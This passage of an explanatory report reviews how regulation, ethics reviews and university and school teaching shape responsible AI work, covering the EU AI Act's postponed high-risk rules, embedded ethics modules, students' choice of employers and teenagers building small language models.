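The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to its risks, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives software that sorts CVs as an example of a high-risk use, so the Act would cover the job-screening model if the company sold or used it in the EU. Those duties do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

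| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and most of the provisions on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; a transparency duty for some older systems that generate content |
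| 2 December 2027 (postponed) | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 (postponed) | Rules for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, a problem legislators shared with the engineers who wanted to test for fairness but had no agreed test. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament timeline shows that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

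*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that postponing the demands doesn't fix them. People who think the demands are about right have a different reason to dislike the delay, because a rejected applicant has to wait until the end of 2027 for the protection.

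### Effects of the Act inside companies

Companies often prepare for a law before it applies. Deng and colleagues found many papers in which companies responded to expected regulation by writing internal policies, creating responsible AI roles and funding that work. Practitioners used future laws, including the AI Act, to persuade colleagues, particularly where a legal department already had influence. In one of these papers, practitioners in Germany attributed their formal requirements for explainable models to regulation, customers' demands and their companies' own risk management. Other researchers worked with developers and compliance specialists on an impact assessment template that would fit the AI Act's requirements.

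This is evidence of preparation. The review's search ended before most of the Act's duties applied, so the review could not include a study comparing teams before and after those duties began. The preparation also had several possible causes, as the German practitioners said.

The postponement might eventually show how much the deadline mattered. Before it, an ethics worker at a company preparing for August 2026 could say that the fairness tests had to be ready by then. The company now has 16 more months, which it could use to run better tests or to move her staff to another product. If companies across Europe cut back on this work after the postponement and similar companies elsewhere did not, that would be good evidence that the European companies had been doing it because of the law.

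According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, the ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues consistently said that regulation would make leaders take responsible AI seriously, especially if it came with fines. Legal standards would also spare these workers from settling difficult trade-offs on their own. But the brief warns against laws that require a particular toolkit or numerical threshold, because no measure suits every application. The unfair job-screening model, for example, would have complied with a law that required only the four-fifths ratio.

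### Ethics reviews for researchers

Conferences and funders can require researchers to think about harm long before there is a product. In 2020, the NeurIPS conference began requiring papers to include a broader impact statement about their effects on society. Researchers with theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no consequences, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Papers that raised serious concerns went to a separate ethics review. Of more than 9,000 submissions, 13 went through this review, and the organisers rejected four on ethical grounds.

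The requirement lasted one year. The checklist that replaced it in 2021 includes a question about whether authors have discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" without having their paper rejected for it. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) compiled the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 papers accepted in 2020 and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. The statements show what researchers were willing to write when required to, but not whether anyone changed a project as a result, and most of the research is finished by the time authors submit a paper.

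Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier and has more power. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme must describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes, and the researchers receive the money only after completing the process. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who helped to create the review, evaluated its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. The panel considered 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and how representative the datasets were.

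In a survey of researchers who had been through the process, all were willing to do so again, and 58 per cent felt it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the margin of error puts the second figure anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent. Researchers may also have been generous to a panel that had just approved their funding. Still, the survey is stronger evidence of influence than the NeurIPS statements, because the respondents reported changes to research that had not yet begun.

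The comparison suggests that timing and consequences matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Stanford's panel discussed a few dozen projects with the researchers, while NeurIPS handled thousands of papers. The panel's attention to each project may have mattered as much as its control over funding, and a large conference would struggle to give each paper that much attention.

A company could copy the Stanford arrangement by releasing a project's budget only after a review. A review panel might have questioned the job-screening project's use of managers' ratings before anyone labelled an application. Other researchers have proposed Algorithm Review Boards for companies, modelled on the boards that protect participants in medical research. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

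### Box-ticking and the standing to object

Critics of formal duties fear that companies will complete the paperwork and carry on as before, as has happened in other fields. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who set up personnel procedures in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence that an employer had taken care, even where its treatment of workers had not changed. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy compliance. A useless procedure can therefore do harm, because the company can point to it when someone complains.

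Practitioners also worry that checks can become a formality. In the workshops run by Madaio and colleagues, one practitioner recalled that people had used security checklists, ticked everything and assumed they were safe, and "they were not good". People misuse checklists even when lives are at risk. Airline pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant, which contributed to several crashes in the 1980s. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners feared that their own work was becoming a formality, usually because they lacked time and staff.

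Defenders reply that even a minimal procedure helps the person who wants to object. If the launch form has a required question about bias, the engineer on the job-screening project can bring up the pass rates for women in answering it, and her colleagues have less reason to blame her for the delay. Surgical checklists give this argument some support. After hospitals introduced them, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

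Both sides could be right about different procedures. A question about bias on a form does little to help an engineer if a manager can write "considered" and launch anyway, but it helps a good deal if someone outside the product team has to read the answer and can delay the release. The uncertainty about who decides, which practitioners described in 2024, is therefore a more serious weakness than the checklist's vague wording. Even a minimal procedure may be worth having while a company works out who should decide, as the accessibility example suggests, but that example rests on one person's memory, and accessibility faults are easier to define than unfairness.

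A requirement that sets an exact threshold is easy to check but also easy to game. An open question is harder to game, but a team can answer it with a few empty sentences. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. This would make empty answers easier to spot, provided the regulator has enough qualified staff to read them.

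### More activity or less harm

None of these studies measured whether a formal role, checklist, ethics review or AI law reduced harm to the people a model affects. They show that companies do more responsible AI work than they used to, and that some of the people involved believe it changes their decisions. The Stanford evaluation comes closest to measuring an effect, but it relied on researchers' own opinions of whether their plans had changed.

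Activity can increase a lot without reducing harm much. Suppose a company releases 50 models a year, and ten have a serious fault that a fairness test would reveal.

| | Models tested | Faults found | Faults fixed | Faulty models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers test a few models | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Testing is compulsory, but product teams decide what to fix | 50 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Testing is compulsory, and a reviewer can delay a launch | 50 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

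In this example, which uses invented numbers, compulsory testing increases the number of tests tenfold but on its own prevents only one more faulty release. An interviewer asking about testing would hear the same encouraging answer in the second and third cases. Ethics workers do report far more control over finding problems than over fixing them, so many companies may be closer to the second case than the third.

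Medicine has better evidence because hospitals can count deaths and complications before and after they introduce a checklist. A large AI company could run a similar test by introducing a compulsory review in some product groups a year before others, in random order, and having outsiders measure the released models' error rates for different groups of people. The company would have to give researchers access to its products and let them publish disappointing results. Few companies have an obvious reason to agree to this, though a regulator could require it.

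## Teaching ethics to university students who build models

A fairness review works only if somebody on the team can recognise a problem and think of a response. Engineers could learn to do this before their first job. Universities teach ethics to computing students in two main ways. One is a separate course, in which students spend a term on subjects such as privacy, fairness and the law. The other is embedded ethics teaching, which puts ethical questions inside technical courses, so students consider whom a model may harm while learning to train one.

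### The case for each design

Supporters of embedded teaching argue that a separate ethics course gives students the wrong idea of their work. If one lecturer teaches them to train a model and another asks a year later whether anyone should use it, they may conclude that answering that question is somebody else's job.

*Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes why Harvard University began adding short ethics modules to its ordinary computing courses in 2017. Grosz and colleagues had taught two elective courses that combined computing with ethics, and noticed that even students committed to ethical reasoning "quickly lost sight" of it when they had a technical design task. They hoped that repeated practice would make ethical thinking a habit, and expected the modules' effects to compound as students met them in one course after another.

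The main argument for a separate course is that it gives students more time for ethics. Harvard courses with embedded ethics typically include one ethics lecture a semester, according to Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. A student might hear about privacy in one course and discrimination in another without ever having to weigh one concern against the other. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a paper on ethics education for technology designers, reports that students get few opportunities to consider the range of ethical concepts or to develop their own coherent view.

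A separate course can also be practical. *Practising responsibility* (2025) describes a course on the ethics of language technology taught at universities in Italy and the Netherlands. Students designed card games for debating ethical questions, and one group prepared a presentation for high school pupils about companies that keep secret how they train their models.

Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, support combining a separate course, where specialists teach ethical theory, with lessons in which technical lecturers cover the ethical questions that arise in their own subject. They point out that a machine learning lecturer doesn't need to read Kant to teach the ethics of machine learning competently.

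### A machine learning lesson at Harvard

One of Harvard's first modules, "Machine Learning and Discrimination", was part of the introductory machine learning course. For each module, a philosopher (a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher) and the course's professor choose a topic together. The philosopher then teaches one or two class sessions and sets an assignment.

The machine learning session began with theories of what makes discrimination wrong. Students then used two kinds of theory to judge the case of an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business reason, but whose results correlated with applicants' race because of past injustice. Discrimination is wrong on an anti-classification theory because it treats people differently based on their race, so an employer that never considers race may have done nothing wrong. On an anti-subordination theory, it is wrong because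 it keeps a disadvantaged group in a lower position, which the same procedure might do. American lawyers are having much the same argument about disparate impact.

The philosopher used this distinction to explain the public dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, and to introduce a mathematical result that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published in 2016. People might want a score to mean the same for every group, so that if 80 per cent of people with a certain score are qualified in one group, 80 per cent are qualified in every other. They might also want it to treat equally qualified people alike, so that qualified people have the same average score in every group, and so do unqualified people. The three researchers proved that if the groups differ in their share of qualified people, only a score that predicts perfectly can do both.

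The result is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a version of the job-screening model gives every applicant either a high or a low score:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 32 |
| High scores | 50, of whom 40 are qualified | 20, of whom 16 are qualified |
| Low scores | 50, of whom 10 are qualified | 80, of whom 16 are qualified |
| Share of qualified applicants with a high score | 80% | 50% |

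In both groups, a person with a high score has an 80 per cent chance of being qualified, and a person with a low score has a 20 per cent chance. An employer could reasonably call this fair. But a qualified person has an 80 per cent chance of a high score in group A and only a 50 per cent chance in group B. The team could give high scores to more people in group B, but without better information it would have to pick them from the group's 80 low scorers, most of whom are unqualified. A high score would then be weaker evidence of being qualified in group B than in group A.

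In one assignment, students designed a hiring algorithm to reduce disparate impact and benefit the labour market, and had to defend their design choices. The exercise is realistic because even a student who understands the mathematics has to decide which kind of fairness to give up.

Grosz and colleagues found that small signals affected how seriously students took a module. They recommend that the assignment count towards the course grade, however little, and that the professor attend the session. Otherwise students may see the ethics as an optional extra, which embedding is meant to prevent.

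The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spread the material more widely through its own introductory course. MIT News' *Learning to think critically about machine learning* describes how graduate students from computing, philosophy and the history of technology added ethical questions to the weekly labs. More than 500 students took the labs in spring 2021. In one lab, on choosing a model's input features, students compared definitions of fairness and considered which features would make a model fair. Serena Booth, one of the graduate students, said most of the 500 were "not there to learn about ethics", so the team tied each social question to that week's technical content.

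### What the evaluations measured

Students generally like these lessons. Grosz and colleagues surveyed classes after each session of the Harvard pilot, and at least 80 per cent of respondents in every course with published results found the session interesting. The share who said it helped them think more clearly about the moral issues ranged from 60 per cent in an introductory AI course to 100 per cent in a course on data systems. The published table has no figures for the machine learning course. Nobody tested the students before and after the sessions, so the survey doesn't measure what they learned.

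A University of Toronto study by Horton, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) is stronger because it had a comparison group. Students in one second-level programming course took two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing. They had to argue for the interests of an assigned group, such as health professionals or people who valued privacy above all. Students in a different course at the same level had no ethics modules. Both groups answered six questions, before and after, about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them.

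Somerset's *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’* gives the results, on a scale with a maximum of 42:

| | Students | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ethics modules | 217 | 28.1 | 32.4 |
| Without ethics modules | 624 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

The students with modules gained about four points more than the others, which is a little over half the typical spread between students. The two groups started at almost the same level, but the researchers had not assigned students to them at random, and women made up 38 per cent of the comparison group but only 24 per cent of the group with modules. The students also rated themselves, so those who had just spent two sessions on ethics may have guessed which answers their teachers hoped for.

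Horton and colleagues followed this in 2023 with a study of students who had modules in several courses. According to the summary in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), students again gained from a first module, but those who had several in one semester did not become more confident than those who had one. Scores fell between semesters, and a module in a later semester brought them back to their earlier level.

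This pattern doesn't fit the compounding effect that Grosz and colleagues expected. The modules seem to work more like a booster, at least for self-rated confidence and interest. The Toronto researchers are fairly optimistic. Their abstract, on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page, suggests that a modest number of modules, spaced over a degree, may be enough to sustain positive attitudes. That would make embedding ethics cheaper for departments. But a habit of ethical thinking should last through a summer holiday, so if the fall in scores reflects how students actually think, many had not formed that habit.

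Confidence is also an ambiguous measure. A student who learns that two definitions of fairness conflict might rightly become less confident. Other students may be confident about a task they have misunderstood, as the industry researchers' confusion about harm to society suggests.

Evaluations elsewhere have mostly measured attitudes too. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) compared 189 pairs of survey responses from before and after modules at Northeastern University. Students' moral attitudes improved, and they felt better prepared for ethical questions in their careers. A before-and-after comparison alone can't rule out other causes, such as a news story about technology in the same weeks. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025), who taught ethics in three courses, also examined students' confidence and their opinions of the teaching.

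*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) covered all kinds of ethics teaching, from full courses to brief modules. Students who had completed some ethics training scored higher on a scale of personal effectiveness, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences. However, students who already felt effective may have been more likely to choose an ethics course. Respondents overall rated technical training as much more important than ethics training.

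*Integrating Ethics within Machine-Learning Courses* (Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot that came closer to the work of building a model. The researchers drew up a list of ethics questions from published literature, and 85 students applied it to their own machine learning projects. The list helped students identify and explain the ethical considerations in those projects. This skill is more useful than general confidence, but the pilot doesn't show whether the students would have asked the same questions without the list a year later, or whether anyone changed a model because of the answers.

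None of these evaluations covered how students behaved when they later built something for an employer. Horton and colleagues (2024) began to address this gap by asking students about their work placements. The results suggest that embedded modules can help students recognise and deal with ethical issues at work, though the researchers say that the question needs further study. In *Responsible Computing*, McDonald, Akinsiku and colleagues (2022) followed students over a longer period and found that they tended to recall and apply the ethics most closely related to their own identity. A man might therefore be less likely than the women in his class to remember a lecture on bias against women, although he could just as easily build a job-screening model.

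A university could test for the habit by giving students an ordinary machine learning assignment a year after the module, using a dataset in which one group has unreliable labels. It could then count how many students check the results by group without being told to. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) calls for such research on the mathematical side of computing, where nobody seems to have tested whether embedded ethics carries over into later technical courses. Meanwhile, the teaching has grown quickly. The University of Toronto reports that courses in the Toronto programme had more than 8,000 enrolments in a single academic year.

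### Why some lecturers leave ethics out

Most lecturers who answer surveys on the subject approve of teaching ethics. Smith and colleagues surveyed 138 people who taught computing in higher education, over 90 per cent of them in the United States. Ninety-three per cent agreed that including ethics prepares students for a career in computing. The survey measured lecturers' beliefs, so it does not show that the teaching works. The invitation mentioned ethics, so lecturers with no interest in it were probably less likely to reply.

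Even in this sympathetic group, 42 respondents taught a course that did not include ethics. Smith and colleagues sorted their reasons into six themes:

- They preferred to leave ethics to other courses or departments.
- Technical topics had a higher priority.
- They thought their subject had nothing to do with ethics.
- They did not control the curriculum.
- They lacked time, incentives or encouragement.
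- They thought ethics would distract students from the main concepts.

Several of these reasons resemble those given by practitioners in companies, who also saw ethics as somebody else's job or put work with a deadline first. Lack of confidence was less of a problem than one might expect, since 67 per cent of all respondents felt able to include ethics in their teaching. One of them, however, worried that colleagues would "do it poorly".

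Fifty-one per cent of respondents thought some computing topics have no ethical side, and those who left ethics out of their teaching often taught mathematics or algorithms. Ethics can be taught even with algorithms, though a proof in discrete mathematics may have no ethical side. *Ethics Training Agents* mentions a course in which students write a program that finds the safest route instead of the shortest one. This requires the same technical knowledge, but students also have to decide what counts as safe.

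A lecturer on algorithms told Smith and colleagues that someone teaching machine learning, "where the connection is obvious", would not have this difficulty. But a few years earlier, Saltz and colleagues had examined syllabuses and found that computing degrees often included ethics, though not often in the core machine learning courses. Practice may have changed since. If it hasn't, an obvious connection is not enough to get ethics into a course, and the shortage of time and incentives probably matters more.

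Lecturers who had a professional community to discuss ethics with were more likely to teach it. This was the only statistically significant difference between those who included ethics and those who didn't. Causation could run either way, because lecturers who start teaching ethics may then look for others who do the same. Respondents who already taught ethics said that online materials helped them most, followed by colleagues at their own institution. A department could provide either fairly cheaply.

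### How students choose employers

For many students, the first ethical decision of their career is where to apply for a job. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about this choice. Ninety of them were in their fourth year or had recently graduated. The survey asked them to rank what mattered to them in a job, with 1 as the most important:

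| Consideration | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Social and ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Ethical concerns came last of the six considerations listed. Respondents could also add their own, which they usually ranked seventh. A ranking shows which considerations matter more but not by how much. Someone who would never work for an arms manufacturer could still rank ethics last if all the jobs she was considering seemed acceptable.

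The survey therefore also asked about five specific issues: military uses, exploitative working conditions, damage to the environment, invasion of privacy and harm to mental health. Respondents chose between four levels of concern, ranging from none to so strong that they would not apply to any company involved. Sixty-five per cent had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. When someone's applications seemed to conflict with a stated concern, the survey gave examples of the company's conduct and asked for an explanation.

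Some of these conflicts were due to ignorance. Eight of the 14 people the survey asked about the environment had not known about the examples. Other conflicts were only apparent, because respondents with a slight concern had said only that they would avoid teams directly involved. But even after learning the facts, only 55 per cent of those who had a concern and had applied to a company connected with it said they were less likely to apply.

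About a fifth of the respondents who would not change their decision said that pay and prestige outweighed their concerns. One said that more money "means further compromised morals. Unfortunately". About as many said that their decision depended on the role or that they needed to find out more, and a similar share argued that large companies could not be avoided or gave another moral argument. Some thought the company would hire someone else. Canadians were more likely to say they were desperate for work, and one would have been grateful for "any type of computing science job at all".

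Abdalla and colleagues describe many of these explanations as moral disengagement, in which people separate their actions from their own moral standards. The label fits the respondent who was unconcerned about mass surveillance because they had nothing to hide, but it is less fair to some of the others. A student who needs to pay rent has a real reason to take a job, and a company can often replace one applicant with another, as happened when a contractor turned down work in the study of software engineers described earlier. Some respondents disagreed that there was a problem, including one who said of military work, "It would be an honor to serve my country".

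Students tended to think that their field cared less about these issues than they themselves did. Among the fourth-year students and recent graduates, 22 per cent were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1 per cent chose that answer to describe the field. This comparison exaggerates the misunderstanding because the survey asked which statement best described the views of *most* job-seeking graduates. If 22 per cent of graduates are strongly concerned, most are not, so even a perfectly informed student would not choose that statement.

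The answers on mental health are better evidence that students underestimate their peers' concern. Seventy-four per cent of respondents had at least a slight concern, yet 43 per cent said that most graduates had none. If students are wrong about their peers, each may keep quiet about a concern that several others share. But they might be right, because the people who filled in an unpaid survey may have cared more than those who ignored it.

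The study's sample was also small and self-selected, recruited through university emails and Reddit forums, so the percentages can't be generalised to all computer science students. The job market was poor, with youth unemployment in Canada at 14.5 per cent, and the same students might have been choosier about jobs in a better year. Abdalla and colleagues note, though, that many people study computing for the money in any case.

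The survey does not show that ethics teaching failed, either. Nearly all the respondents attended universities that required some, so there was no untaught group to compare them with. The teaching may also have had little to do with choosing an employer. Abdalla and colleagues looked at ethics syllabuses from the six universities with the most respondents, and only one explicitly addressed students' responsibilities as future workers. Applying to a large company is also different from building a harmful model, since someone who joins Microsoft for the salary may test her models for fairness more carefully than someone at a charity.

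### How hiring affects what students learn

Employers influence students' priorities before they hire them. For *Entering the Techlash*, Sarder and Fiesler (2022) interviewed students about ethics in their job searches. Even students who valued and understood ethics believed that companies did not value it, which made the prospect of raising ethical questions at work daunting. Smith and colleagues add that students in the study thought their ethics education might eventually help them in a job but would not help them get one.

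Students can conclude that ethics is unimportant without anyone telling them so. If a company's interviews test only programming, a student with one free evening before an interview will practise programming. Abdalla and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of selection for jobs, internships and laboratory places led students to see ethical judgement as unnecessary. Lecturers respond to the same pressure. Georgia Tech, reporting on surveys about ethics in its own computing courses, says one reason for resistance is that some educators think technical content does more to help students find work. When lecturers leave out ethics for this reason, they confirm students' assumption that employers don't value it.

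The job-search survey offers slight evidence that employers influence where students apply. Eighty-three per cent of respondents from the universities of Waterloo and Toronto had applied to one of the five large companies, compared with 40 per cent from Queen's University. Those companies actively recruit at Waterloo and Toronto. But the figures cover only 42 people, and ambitious students may choose Waterloo because of its links with employers.

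The degree itself may be part of the problem. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech followed engineering students at four American colleges and found that their concern for public welfare declined during their studies. Their level of concern was also related to what their programmes emphasised. Cech concluded that such concerns "are not highly valued in students' professional identities as engineers". The students were not all in computing, and the study predates most embedded ethics programmes. Still, it suggests that universities add their own priorities to those they pass on from employers.

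Avnoon and colleagues traced engineers' attitudes to ethics to the culture of the profession, while ethics workers mostly blamed deadlines and rewards. The evidence from universities fits both explanations, because students meet the profession's culture and employers' demands at the same time. An employer could help to distinguish between them by asking about a model's possible harms in technical interviews and telling universities that it does so. If students then became more interested in ethics teaching, what employers looked for when hiring had probably been part of the problem. Sarder and Fiesler recommend closer collaboration between universities and companies, and teaching that prepares students to stand up for responsible technology.

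### From a requirement to a design decision

A graduate who wants to act on a concern still has to know what to change. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) point out in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* that an engineer can care about fairness without knowing how to build it into a system. They cite a 2026 survey in which people found it particularly hard to turn ethical requirements into design measures. A statement of principles is unlikely to help enough, as the experiment with the ACM's code of ethics also suggests.

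Their training framework has four steps. Participants identify the ethical issues in a project with the help of a checklist, decide which general requirements each issue involves, choose practical measures with the help of a catalogue, and look for conflicts between requirements. Sessions last three hours, and groups may choose at most eight measures in the main exercises, so they have to set priorities.

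In one exercise, a fictional self-driving taxi collects an elderly patient from a hospital. The patient rejects a pick-up point around the corner, so the taxi goes to the main entrance, where it blocks an ambulance for two minutes until a remote operator moves it. Engineers might classify this as a problem of safety or of human oversight, and the choice affects which measures they consider. If they call it a safety problem, they might ban pick-ups at the entrance, which would protect ambulances but make the taxi less useful to patients who can't walk far. If they call it an oversight problem, they might look for ways to alert the operator sooner.

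Prégent and Grinbaum tried the framework with more than 400 people in 2026, including engineering students, AI researchers, members of research ethics committees and policymakers. Participants readily raised ethical questions but struggled to move from an issue to a measure, so the framework makes them name the requirement in between. Technical experts sometimes focused on one technical fault and overlooked everything else, while some people training as reviewers wanted to adopt dozens of measures at once. Beginners found the full exercise so demanding that the framework now has a version for them that leaves out choosing measures.

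This last adjustment is sensible for a three-hour session, but it means that beginners practise spotting problems but not solving them. Ethics workers in companies already face the same imbalance. Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure what participants learned, and they call for research on whether the training helps people design better systems. The results could well be disappointing, since technical guidance in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues helped only the engineers who understood it.

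## Teaching teenagers and other beginners who build models

Many people build models without taking a university course, including school pupils, hobbyists and office workers who use no-code tools to train models by clicking through menus. Teenagers don't face the launch deadlines or promotion decisions that professional developers do. If they also leave ethics out of their models, those pressures can't be the whole explanation.

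### What beginners' tools show and hide

Any tool for beginners has to hide part of the work. With Google's Teachable Machine, for example, a pupil can show objects to a camera, train an image classifier and immediately see its confidence score for each object. She learns that her examples shape the model, but she doesn't see how the software found a pattern in them or which people the model might work badly for.

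For the 2018 paper *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues interviewed 14 people who were building models outside the classroom, for their own purposes, without a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or AI. They also interviewed ten professional consultants and collected 98 survey responses from other non-experts. Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success, which can badly mislead them. If 50 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable, a model that rejects everyone is 95 per cent accurate. Some non-experts started using their models as soon as the accuracy looked good, unaware of likely problems such as bias.

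The consultants spent up to two months deciding what problem a model should solve, and they kept checking the model after release. Most non-experts went straight from a goal to building a model, and their only way of improving it was to add more data. They also trusted their results more than the consultants did.

Most of these non-experts were trained software engineers who preferred to write or copy code, so this can't simply be blamed on simplified tools. A script copied from the internet also hides choices, because it comes with someone else's method of evaluating the model. In some cases the accuracy figure was enough. One developer built a model that recognised sounds in his house, such as the microwave finishing. It worked only there, but he didn't need it to work anywhere else.

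Tools for schools have a similar gap. *From Demo to Design in Teaching Machine Learning* (Bilstrup, Kaspersen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 34 tools and activities and recorded which design decisions each one covered.

| Decision | Tools and activities that covered it |
|---|---|
| What the model is for | 16 |
| Which examples to train it on | 21 |
| Which features of each example to use | 9 |
| Which type of model to use | 9 |
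| How to compare models during training | 1 |
| How the software searches for a good model | 1 |
| How to present the output | 16 |
| How to judge the model in use | 10 |

Only one activity had pupils think about how to compare models during training, although a designer making that comparison decides which mistakes matter most. For a job-screening model, someone has to decide whether rejecting a good applicant is worse than selecting a poor one. When activities did cover a design decision, they mostly had pupils aim for the best-performing model and avoided trade-offs. For example, nine activities had pupils choose features but paid little attention to whether some features were too sensitive to use.

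Bilstrup and colleagues call this the "demo" approach, because it demonstrates what machine learning can do. They accept that it gets pupils interested, but want teachers to add a "design" approach in which pupils compare alternatives and justify their choices. They searched in August 2020, so they missed the tools that followed the spread of chatbots.

*Unpacking Approaches to Learning and Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Education* (Morales-Navarro and Kafai, 2023) reviewed 72 studies of school-age learners. In 40 of them, pupils mainly built datasets and trained models, but only 12 of those 40 addressed ethics or justice. These discussions were often about commercial products. For instance, children redesigned YouTube or a voice assistant, then trained their own classifier without asking the same questions about it.

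The review excluded studies that discussed ethics without teaching how models work, so the figure of 12 in 40 measures how often lessons on building models include ethics and is a poor guide to how often schools teach AI ethics. Morales-Navarro and Kafai also found exceptions. In one study, children assessed the ethics of their own classifiers. In another, pupils played a card game in which they considered whether users of their system would know it was collecting data about them.

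### Sixteen teenagers and seven language models

The workshop study by Morales-Navarro and colleagues from March 2026, cited at the start for its claims about professionals, tried to combine ethics with model building. Sixteen teenagers aged 14 and 15 took part in an after-school programme at a science centre in the north-eastern United States. Over five days in July 2025, with help from five adults, they built very small language models, which learn from text to predict what comes next.

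A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a single character, that software converts into a number for a model to use in calculations. The teenagers' first datasets contained between about 22,000 and 230,000 tokens, while the developers of GPT-4 used more than a trillion. A person could read the smallest of the teenagers' datasets in an afternoon.

On the first day, the teenagers arranged cards to show how they thought AI worked and acted out the parts of an artificial neuron. On the second, they compared text from nine models trained on scripts of the television series *Friends*. The models differed in the number of training rounds and in "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is.

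The teams collected their own text on the third day. They also filled in an ethical matrix, a table that lists the people a project affects against the values at stake so designers can look for conflicts. Each team then chose the number of training rounds and the temperature, and researchers trained the models overnight because the centre's computers weren't powerful enough.

On the fourth day, each team chose three cards with questions about issues such as harm and discrimination, presented its answers, and took questions from the others. The teams also studied their models' output and revised their datasets for a second night of training. They presented the results on the fifth day.

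| What the model wrote | Tokens in first dataset | Change to the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes from television shows | 22,790 | Laid the recipes out more clearly |
| Recipes from many cuisines | 186,516 | Deleted gibberish and added spaces |
| *Transformers* film scripts | 217,879 | Replaced explicit words |
| Graduation speeches | 43,745 | Removed personal details, such as relatives' names |
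| Horror scripts based on the children's cartoon *Bluey* | 226,484 | Removed explicit language, web links and one film; added 20 *Bluey* episodes |
| Song lyrics | 93,616 | Changed the sources |
| Animal facts | 85,643 | Removed references and symbols |

The models were not very good, and one generated recipe listed a cup of milk three times in a row. But the teams could see that their text had shaped the output, and several changed the text for at least partly ethical reasons. Shark (all names are pseudonyms), who worked on the lyrics model, said his team had replaced explicit words to make the output suitable for children. Evaluations of university ethics teaching have rarely recorded changes to a model.

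The researchers analysed 26 hours of recordings from the last three days and identified ten technical and ten socio-ethical ideas. Some technical ideas were accurate, such as that a model learns by adjusting numerical weights, and others were mistaken, such as that a model answers by searching its training text. The socio-ethical ideas concerned responsibility, copyright, creativity, jobs, efficiency, misinformation and discrimination. The researchers didn't count how many teenagers expressed each one.

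When the teenagers talked about data, they drew on both technical and socio-ethical ideas. Mordecai, who worked on the graduation speeches, said that if the model made a bad decision, "we're responsible because we gave it the information it needs". Butterfly, whose family is Nigerian-American, looked for Nigerian recipes to add to her team's dataset, and Drummer Boy added Dominican ones. They were deciding whose food to include in the training data, which is both a technical and a socio-ethical choice.

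All the links the researchers recorded between the two kinds of ideas involved datasets. None involved temperature, although the teenagers chose that setting too. A higher temperature makes a recipe generator more likely to produce strange combinations, which could matter for safety. One member of the television-recipe team worried about illness and suggested a notice saying the team was not liable, but the notice would not have changed the model.

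The teenagers also disagreed about who was responsible, and some contradicted themselves. India, another member of that team, thought users were responsible because "the system provides what the consumer asks". Ricardo, who built the animal-facts model, blamed the system for wrong information but its designers for harm to people. The practitioners Orr and Davis interviewed in Australia had also passed responsibility to users and machines. The teenagers had no employer to blame, so corporate hierarchy can't be the only reason people shift responsibility.

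Most of the socio-ethical ideas came up during activities designed to prompt them, and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether building a model helped the teenagers think about ethics more than discussing the same cards about someone else's model would have. The participants were also keen on science and technology, and eleven had already taken a computing course or workshop.

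### Understanding in pieces

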